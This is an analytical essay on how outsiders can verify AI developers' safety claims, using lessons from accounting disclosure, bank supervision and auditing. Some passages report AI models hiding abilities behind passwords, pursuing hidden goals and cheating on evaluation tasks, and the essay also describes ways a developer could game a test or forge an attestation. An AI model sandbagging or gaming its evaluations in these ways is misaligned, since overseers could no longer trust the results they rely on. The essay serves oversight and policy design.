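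The banks did this partly by changing what they owned and partly by changing how they classified it. Owning fewer assets that nobody can price may be good for investors, but moving an asset from Level 3 to Level 2 without better data leaves investors worse informed, because the asset now looks safer.

*Risk Shifting and Fair Value Accounting in the Banking Industry* found no overall effect of SFAS 157 on how much the 100 largest listed American banks invested in hard-to-sell securities. Banks most likely to need cash at short notice cut their holdings, while those with less need for cash increased theirs. This doesn't contradict Iselin and Nicoletti, who studied one narrow class of assets and used private banks for comparison.

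One way to reduce avoidance is to make disclosures depend less on a label the firm chooses. *Feedback summary—IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* records that the IASB made a similar proposal, to end the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 in its disclosure requirements.

### Why lists of single bonds exposed more

Hanley and colleagues could compare insurers' values because the filings list every bond separately. Summary tables in accounts don't allow this comparison because they combine the bonds.

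Suppose a fund owns 20 loans that will each pay $100 million in five years. They should be discounted at rates from 8% to 14%, with several at 14%. If the fund discounts one of those at 10% instead, the loan's value rises nearly 20%, from $51.9 million to $62.1 million. The range in the accounts is still 8% to 14%, and the simple average rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points, so no reader would notice. If the fund had to list each loan's value, anyone who knew how another owner valued the same loan could spot the problem in minutes.

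Being able to detect bias did not prevent it, however. Hogan and colleagues' data on property insurers begin in 2012, after SFAS 157 and ASU 2011-04, yet the values of more than a third of the holdings differed from the consensus by over 5%. The errors might have been worse without the rules. But the insurers were already filing detailed lists, so such lists seem to reduce bias only if someone with authority compares the entries and acts on what they find.

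### What the disclosures cost

Firms that prepare accounts were less enthusiastic about the disclosures than those who read them. In the IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* (2018), companies identified two Level 3 disclosures, the reconciliation and the numerical sensitivity analysis, as the most expensive to produce. Most of those who questioned the reconciliation told the IASB that managers produced it only to comply and did not use it themselves. Some respondents also described a "tick-box" approach, in which firms provide every required item whether or not it matters.

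Duff & Phelps, a valuation firm, argued that ranges of inputs and sensitivity figures have very limited value for a mixed portfolio. The European Banking Authority thought the sensitivity figures were crucial to understanding banks' balance sheets, and said that producing them makes bank staff look harder at their assumptions. Both could be right, since the figures can be useful to a bank's own risk managers before the bank combines them into a single published line.

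The IASB concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs, though it could not easily measure either. Each side's view was predictable, because readers get the information without paying for it directly. But if managers do not use the reconciliation, a regulator should at least ask whether a cheaper disclosure would serve readers equally well.

### What AI developers must disclose

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models, and it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues explain. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments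 of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers.

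The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code, published in July 2025, also requires a report for each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. The report should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the code. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

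California's summaries resemble the tables in company accounts. A developer could comply by publishing one score for each test, without disclosing the number of attempts, its other scores or how close the conclusion was. The European code is more like the insurers' filings, since the regulator receives details that the public does not. But five sample transcripts are too few to reveal much. If one in ten transcripts contained a serious flaw, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five did.

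Penalties for breaking a framework may also encourage developers to write vague ones. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. They noted that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Some developers had weakened their commitments without publishing a record of what changed or why.

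More specific promises seem feasible. A company that matched the best of the 12 developers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But that score would not show whether the company kept its promises or obeyed the laws.

Researchers have proposed more detailed standards for individual tests. Under STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, a developer should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how they interpreted the results. The developer should also report a human baseline, which the laws do not guarantee because they describe summaries only in general terms. A score of 45% is much more worrying if experts score 40% on the same questions than if they score 90%.

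### A Level 3 table for one AI evaluation

The table below is a draft of what a developer could report about one test. The figures are invented. The test has 100 private biology tasks, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more.

| Entry | Example | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model is below the 50% threshold | Public |
| Model tested | The final version, without safeguards | Public |
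| Inputs | Ten attempts per task, search and coding tools, a second AI model as grader | Public, but exact prompts and tools for the regulator only |
| Range tried | 20% with one attempt and basic tools, up to 45% with ten attempts and better tools | Public |
| Runs | Six complete runs, and one abandoned after a tool crashed | Numbers public, logs for the regulator only |
| Human baseline | Experts scored 55% | Public |
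| Sensitivity | 51% if partly successful answers count; extra training not tried | Public |
| Changes since the last report | Best score up from 30% to 45%: 8 points from the new model, 9 from better tools, minus 2 from dropping easy tasks | Public |
| Results by task | Score and transcript for each of the 100 tasks | Regulator only |
| Withheld | Task texts and answers (could help build weapons); tool designs (trade secret) | List and reasons public, material for the regulator only |

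The sensitivity entry shows how fragile the conclusion is. A different grading rule would put the model over the threshold, extra training might too, and chance could have lowered the score by a few points. A developer that published only "below the threshold" would have said nothing false, but a regulator who saw this entry would probably still ask for the safeguards.

The entry on changes serves the same purpose as the reconciliation in a fund's accounts. To fill it in, the developer runs last year's method on the new model, which gives 38%, then adds each change to the method in turn. More than half of the rise came from better tools, so the previous report probably understated what the previous model could do. Without this breakdown, readers might attribute the whole rise to the new model and never question the earlier claim.

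Publishing the scores carries some risk, because would-be attackers can see which models are worth trying. But they would still lack the prompts and tools that produced the highest scores, and the public needs the numbers to judge whether the developer's conclusion is sensible. Results by task are riskier to publish, because even a list of the steps the model does well might help someone build a weapon. They are also the closest equivalent of the insurers' lists of bonds, and a regulator could use them to find a cluster of high scores on the most dangerous tasks that isn't visible in the average.

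The accounting rules suggest some mistakes to avoid when requiring such a table. Developers should not be able to leave out the inputs because an outside company ran the test, as 16 of Deloitte's 24 companies did when they used outside prices. The duty should apply to every internal evaluation that a safety claim depends on, including staff surveys, or developers could escape it by relying on evidence it did not cover. Regulators could limit the burden by exempting tests whose results could not change the conclusion, since filling in a table for those would be the sort of box-ticking that companies complained about to the IASB.

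## Can a safety result be tested without relying on the developer's measurement?

Outsiders can test some safety results without trusting the developer's figures, but each method settles only part of a safety claim. Giving several developers the same test case shows how much a result depends on who measures it. Government testers can measure a model themselves, though the public may never see what they find. Sealed computers and cryptographic proofs can establish that a stated model got a stated score on a stated test, but they can't show that the test was a good one.

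### One portfolio, many banks

A supervisor can't easily tell from one bank's risk estimate whether the bank's model is cautious or rash, because every bank owns different assets. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international capital rules, avoided this problem by asking many banks to estimate the risk of identical holdings. Any differences in the estimates then had to come from the banks' methods or from rules their national supervisors had added.

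*Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Market Risk*, published by the Committee in January 2013, compared the results when 15 banks ran the same 26 invented trading portfolios through their models. For one portfolio of mixed assets, the capital required ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. National supervisors' surcharges explained some of the gap. Much of the rest came from modeling choices, such as how many years of past prices to use.

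A study of loans followed in July, in which 32 banking groups estimated the chance that the same governments, banks and companies would default, and the loss if they did. The groups largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky they were. The Committee calculated that such differences could move a bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10%, although 22 of the 32 groups stayed within one point. For a bank with $10 billion of capital, adding $25 billion of risk-weighted assets would lower the ratio from 10% to 8%.

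AI developers may have the same weakness. A developer can be right that its new model is more capable than its last one and still be badly wrong about how close either is to a dangerous threshold.

The European Banking Authority compares banks' models every year under a 2013 EU law. Banks report their models' results for the same portfolios, the authority publishes the spread, and national supervisors must investigate any bank whose figures are far from its peers'. The law also warns supervisors against correcting outliers in ways that push banks towards one preferred method or encourage herd behavior. This warning is sensible because the outlier may be the only bank that is right. If the portfolio is invented, there are no real losses to show which bank is right.

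### A common test case for AI developers

If every developer ran the same questions on its own model, the scores would differ partly because the models differ. To isolate the tester's effect, a regulator would have to give every developer's evaluation team the same model and ask each team how dangerous it is.

The regulator would have one advantage over bank supervisors, because whoever builds the shared model can plant an ability in it and so know what a test should find. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Extra training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. A team that reported such a model as weak would therefore have missed an ability it could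 have found.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts and didn't find it. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps, but the result suggests that a reviewer with only a customer's access can miss a serious problem.

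Suppose a shared model can solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks when testers draw out its full ability. Three developers' teams report 57%, 55% and 52%, but a fourth reports 31%, so it found only about half of the model's ability. If the fourth developer reports 30% for its own model, against a threshold of 50%, the regulator should consider that the true figure could be as high as 58%. This correction is rough, because a team may be better at drawing out the abilities of its own model than those of an unfamiliar one, but it would still justify asking the developer to test again.

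Such an exercise would need a neutral body to build a new model each time, because the planted ability would become known. It would also need a common way of stating the answer, which developers lack. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 developers would score only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk, its worst result in any area. They also found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. A model with a planted ability would help prevent this, because a team could not do well just by agreeing with the others.

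Developers would know they were taking a test and could assign their best people to it. The results would show what a team can do, which may be better than what it does in the rushed weeks before a release.

Common test cases help show whether a developer's measurements can support its conclusions, but not whether the developer tested its own model as described or how dangerous that model is.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

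In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards for the tests.

OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved about as well as the Claude models or better.

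These were new measurements by people with no stake in making the tested model look good. A rival's staff also bring different tests, so they may find problems that the developer's staff did not think to look for. But both companies had more experience with their own models, so a poor score could mean that the testers had set up an unfamiliar model badly. OpenAI cautioned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

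The companies' incentives are also mixed. A competitor gains from finding a flaw and so has reason to search hard, but two companies that expect to test each other again may both prefer to be gentle. All the models were already on sale, so the exercise could not have influenced their release. Unlike the banking exercises, it did not have both companies measure the same object, so it revealed little about which company measures better.

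### Testing by the American government

A government laboratory can test a safety claim directly by making its own measurements instead of relying on the developer's. In the United States this has been the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them.

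On May 5, 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from its parent agency, NIST, developers let the center test models before release and often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

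This access removes several obstacles outsiders usually face, including a protected model's refusals. A tester with security clearance can also write questions that no company's staff could see.

The public has learned little from the results. In June the Trump administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November the center had stopped publishing its research and been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, adds that the center had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

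Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Outsiders can't tell which has happened while the findings stay private. American car safety regulators, by contrast, crash cars into walls and publish the data.

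### A classified test for hacking ability

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a separate process for models that are good at hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".

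Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. According to PPC Land (2026), an earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the president delayed signing after companies objected.

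The order covers only cyber abilities. A model could pass this review and still be dangerous because of its abilities in biology or because it deceives its users. The 30 days also limit how thoroughly testers can elicit a model's abilities, and developers can decline the review.

The testing seems to have had consequences before the framework was finished. On June 26, OpenAI said it would limit GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers approved by the administration, according to The US News' *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*. Anthropic also restricted new models after a cyber review. The public could infer that the government had found something worrying, but not how worrying it was. OpenAI's restriction also didn't address dangers inside the company, such as the internal evaluation of the same model that led to the Hugging Face breach.

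### The dispute over secrecy

The White House announced on August 3 that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was ready. It did not release the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished more than a month later.

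On September 9, a group of 28 organizations asked the president to publish it. Their letter, posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), was signed by groups as politically different as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. But they argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, the requirements and how the process works, and that Congress needed this information to write good laws.

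They also argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the preview had largely excluded developers of open-source models. A small company can't prepare for a test whose rules it has never seen, and may not know whether taking part is worth the trouble.

Officials have the same good reasons as developers to keep test questions secret. Those reasons apply much less to the rules, such as how many attempts testers make, what happens to a model above the threshold, and whether a developer can appeal. Even publishing the names of the models the government has tested would help, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a model without the "covered" label fell below the threshold or was never tested.

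The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the separate problem that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. If the standard is bad, no outside expert is in a position to notice. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, which would limit the extra cost and delay. The public would still depend on secret work, but a second group of experts would have checked it.

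A shortage of qualified testers could limit independent testing. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose analysis PPC Land describes, warns that a broad definition of a covered model would overwhelm the few people able to test them, while a narrow one would let dangerous models through. Nguyen adds that a model that looks unremarkable alone can become a powerful hacking tool once connected to other software. Testers therefore need to examine whole systems, which takes more time and people.

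### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, covering abilities in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. In June 2026, the institute released parts of the software behind its evaluations.

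Published software lets outsiders look for mistakes in how the institute tests and repeat some of its methods on models they can use. A report on trends is less useful for checking a safety claim. It can show that models in general are getting better at hacking, but not that a particular company's model falls below that company's threshold.

The UK AI Security Institute's access to models depends on other people's permission. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had done so. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI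 models* (Kelly, 2026) said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report described in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Even the European Commission, which has legal powers over these companies, needed American permission to access Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, according to people cited by PPC Land.

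The three arrangements leave the public with very different amounts of information.

| Arrangement | What the government tests | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| The American center's agreements | Models before and after release, often without safeguards | Which companies take part, and that there had been over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| The June 2026 order | Cyber abilities, for up to 30 days | The text of the order, but not the metrics or the threshold |
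| Britain's institute | Models before and after release, in several areas of risk | Trends across more than 30 systems, and some of the testing software |

A result from any of them is an independent measurement, so it is better evidence than another review of the developer's report, although evaluation awareness can still distort it. But if nobody publishes the result, people outside the government have to trust an official's word instead of a company's.

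### A sealed computer

Testing a model requires the developer's weights and the tester's questions, which each side wants to keep secret from the other. Computer scientists have two ways to produce a trustworthy score without revealing either. The one that takes less computation is a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that encrypts whatever it is working on so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change it.

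A test inside one could work like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that loads a model, asks it the questions, grades the answers and outputs only the total score. Both read the code.
2. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, and the tester publishes a hash of the questions. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.
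3. The sealed environment loads the program. The chip calculates the program's hash and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. Both sides check the attestation, which tells them that a genuine chip is running the agreed program and nothing else.
5. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the tester sends the encrypted questions. The program decrypts them inside the environment and confirms that they match the published hashes.
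6. The program runs the test and outputs the score, signed together with the three hashes.

Anyone can then check the signature to confirm that this program, with these questions and this model, produced this score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind, which was used to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model with downloadable weights.

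Sealing adds little computing time. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran models of up to 70 billion parameters with the chips' protection on and off. The protection slowed the models by less than 7% for most typical queries and made almost no difference for the largest models.

The main weakness is that someone with physical access to the server can break the protection. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *TEE.fail*, attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can falsely attest that a program ran in a sealed environment. On AMD machines, they extracted secret keys from software running inside the sealed environment, and they showed that the attack also undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

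The attacker must be able to open the machine. This is a modest worry for a bank that rents sealed computers from a cloud company, because the cloud company has little to gain from attacking its customers. It is a larger worry for safety tests, because the developer usually controls the computers and has a reason to cheat. A regulator could put the machine in a building that neither side controls, but the developer would then have to send its most valuable file there.

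### A proof without the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The verifier relies on mathematics instead of trusting a chip, and the developer can run everything on its own computers.

Such proofs depend on the fact that checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that

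A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], and A × B = C = [19 22; 43 50],

where the semicolon separates the rows. A verifier who doesn't want to redo the multiplication picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and calls the pair r. Multiplying B by r gives (28, 38), and multiplying A by that gives (104, 236). Multiplying C by r also gives (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the last result would be (104, 239), and the verifier would know that C was wrong.

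The saving is trivial here but grows with the size of the matrices. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the direct method takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million. The developer has to commit to C before seeing r, or it could construct a false answer that passes. If the verifier picks the random numbers from a large enough range, the chance that a wrong answer passes is negligible.

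In this example the verifier can see both matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer instead publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash does. The verifier then checks equations about the committed numbers without seeing them. The developer produces a proof for each step of the model's calculation and combines the proofs into one short file.

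The developer pays for this convenience in computing time.

| Work | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), *zkGPT* | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion parameters | Under 25 seconds |
| Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), *zkLLM* | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |

In *zkLLM*, the 15 minutes covered one pass through a text of 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes and took only seconds to check. A test with 100 short questions and ten attempts at each would need 1,000 such proofs, which would take about ten days on the same equipment. A developer could divide that work among many machines and finish in an afternoon.

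The tests that matter most are harder to prove. An AI agent working on a long task can produce a million tokens. At the same rate, the proof for one attempt would take about five days, not counting the extra work that long texts require. Leading models are probably much larger too. If proving time grew in proportion to size, the proof for a model that used a trillion parameters for each token would take 19 hours for a single pass through 2,048 tokens.

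Sampling would cut the time needed to prove short transcripts from about ten days to half a day. The developer would first commit to the transcripts of all 1,000 attempts, and the tester would then choose 50 at random and ask for proofs of only those. If the developer had faked a tenth of the transcripts, it would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. Faking 1% would usually go unnoticed, but it could change the score by at most one percentage point.

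Rounding is a smaller problem. These proofs use whole numbers, while developers normally run their models with decimals. The two calculations therefore differ slightly, which may occasionally change an answer. A tester could check whether this matters by comparing the two versions on public questions.

### What a proven score leaves open

Both methods are better than a review of the logs at establishing whether the developer made the measurement as described, but they do little to answer the other two questions. A developer could prove that its model scored 20% on 100 biology questions even if those questions had nothing to do with making a weapon.

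The proof also covers only the elicitation in the program. If the program gives the model one attempt and no tools, the proof confirms only the score under those conditions. An outsider who can see the program can at least criticize it, which is more than most developers allow now. But finding the prompts and tools that work best takes trial and error, and testers would have to do this before they finalized the program.

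A developer could also run the test many times and publish only the proof with the lowest score. To prevent this, the tester can keep the key to the questions and release it only for an agreed number of runs. But if the questions leak, the developer can practice on them or train its model on them, and the proof will still be valid even though the score is inflated or deflated.

A proven score also does not show that customers are using the tested model. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests letting a customer ask for proof that a particular answer came from a model with the same fingerprint as the tested one. Occasional checks would make it risky for a developer to swap models. But a matching fingerprint would not show that the safeguards around the model are the same, or that they are running. For example, Anthropic's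 contractors used the right models for eleven months while the filters were off. Customers also could not run these checks on a model that only the developer's staff use.

Some evidence behind safety claims can't be tested this way. A program can count the answers in a staff survey, but it can't show that the staff felt free to answer honestly. Nor can it show that a set of logs was complete to begin with, even if it can show that nobody altered them after a certain date.

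If the sealed program outputs only a total score, secrecy also prevents the tester from seeing what the model did to earn it. METR looked at individual runs and discovered that Claude Opus 4.6 had cheated on some of its tasks, which the score alone would not have shown. The tester could ask for the program to release a random sample of transcripts as well, but each one would reveal a question to the developer, and that question would have to be replaced before the next test. Writing new questions about weapons or hacking requires experts, and governments and reviewers already have too few of them.

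## Who should choose, pay and oversee the reviewers?

Reviewers tend to go easy on clients who can replace them, so a developer should not choose and pay its own reviewer directly. The best evidence is a trial of pollution auditors in India, whose reports became far more accurate when the auditors no longer depended on the factories they checked. As of late 2026, the American arrangements for reviewing AI developers still let the developer choose its reviewer. The European Union has given its own officials the power to examine models, though their use of it is at an early stage.

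### When the client chooses the checker

An auditor who refuses to approve a listed company's figures may lose the client and many years of fees. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, tested whether British companies exploit this. Companies that change auditors after a bad opinion often get another bad one, partly because many of them are in real trouble. To isolate the effect of switching, Lennox estimated the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to switch. By these estimates, the companies would have received more bad opinions, so their actual choices had helped them. The result depends on how well a statistical model can predict opinions that no auditor gave.

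Credit rating agencies allow a cleaner comparison because one of them changed who paid for its ratings. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, when it began charging the companies too. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did before the change, but not after. Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or came from weaker borrowers.

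Being paid by a client does not always bias an auditor. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors who earned more from consulting for a struggling client were no less likely to warn that it might fail. The researchers suggest that auditors stay independent because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, went out of business after the scandal. Reviewers of AI developers probably feel less of this pressure, because a mistaken opinion about a rare catastrophe may never come to light.

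### A trial with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator in 473 factories. They randomly assigned 233 factories to new rules, and the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

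The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- A second team repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. If the auditors were right about the 7%, more than half of their clean reports (52 of every 93) were false. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

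Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest factories making most of the reduction.

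Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. A smokestack reading is also much simpler than a judgement about catastrophic risk. But that makes the result more worrying for AI, because most of the Gujarat auditors' clean reports were false even though they had an agreed method, a numerical limit and a physical quantity that anyone with the right equipment could measure again.

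### The regulator created after Enron

Before Enron collapsed, American auditors mostly reviewed one another through their own professional body. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave that oversight to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the board's five members, and fees on listed companies and brokers fund it. The board inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years if they have fewer. It can also fine auditors or bar them from the work.

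Congress let companies keep choosing their auditors, but required a committee of independent directors to hire and oversee them, so that executives would no longer pick who checked their figures. It also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over the client after five years.

Some foreign governments, including China's, long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors could be inspected with those whose auditors could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*,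 Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) studied auditors whose inspections began at different times. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising earnings once inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Auditors who fear an inspection may issue extra warnings just to protect themselves, and investors' trust doesn't prove that the accounts were accurate. But both studies, which used different methods, suggest that inspections improved audits.

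Some auditors also cheated on the inspections. From 2015, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees, and the firm rechecked some of those audits beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator that rechecks reviewers' work would also have to keep secret which reviews it plans to check, in a field where people often move between the developers, the reviewers and the government.

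### California's voluntary reviewers

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates state-designated reviewers called independent verification organizations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first law of its kind in the country (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide what a reviewer must show to qualify.

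The enacted text of *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) lets a developer pay its reviewer reasonable market rates if no part of the payment depends on the result. This prevents the developer from offering a bonus for a pass, but the developer can still choose a lenient reviewer or replace a strict one the next year. Reviewers therefore still face pressure to be lenient, which the Gujarat trial removed.

The law has other gaps. No developer has to hire a reviewer. The law does not entitle a reviewer to see a model, its test results or any internal records, and the reviewer has no duty to publish its findings. Reviewers must report to the agency and the legislature each year, but those reports cover their methods, governance and funding. The agency can suspend or drop a reviewer for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. But it does not have to re-examine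 a sample of reviews, the way PCAOB inspectors re-examine a sample of audits, so it may learn of a bad review only if somebody complains.

Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. In one, passing would have given a developer a complete defense against lawsuits over harm the model caused. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and under the final law an audit is only one piece of evidence in court. Removing the protection gave developers less reason to volunteer, but it was probably wise, because the protection would have made a pass extremely valuable while the developer still chose who granted it.

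Legislators also dropped a proposed public commission from the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes that July's version, in which a seven-member commission would have written both minimum and advanced safety standards. Its members would have included the attorney general and the head of the state's accountancy board, or their representatives. Under the final law, an existing agency instead sets criteria for reviewers and consults working groups on standards.

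Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A pre-enactment version summarized by CalMatters barred auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it and from retaliating against whistleblowers on their own staff. Violators could lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general.

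### The White House accord

Twenty days later, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

1. Controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop it from hacking other systems.
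2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

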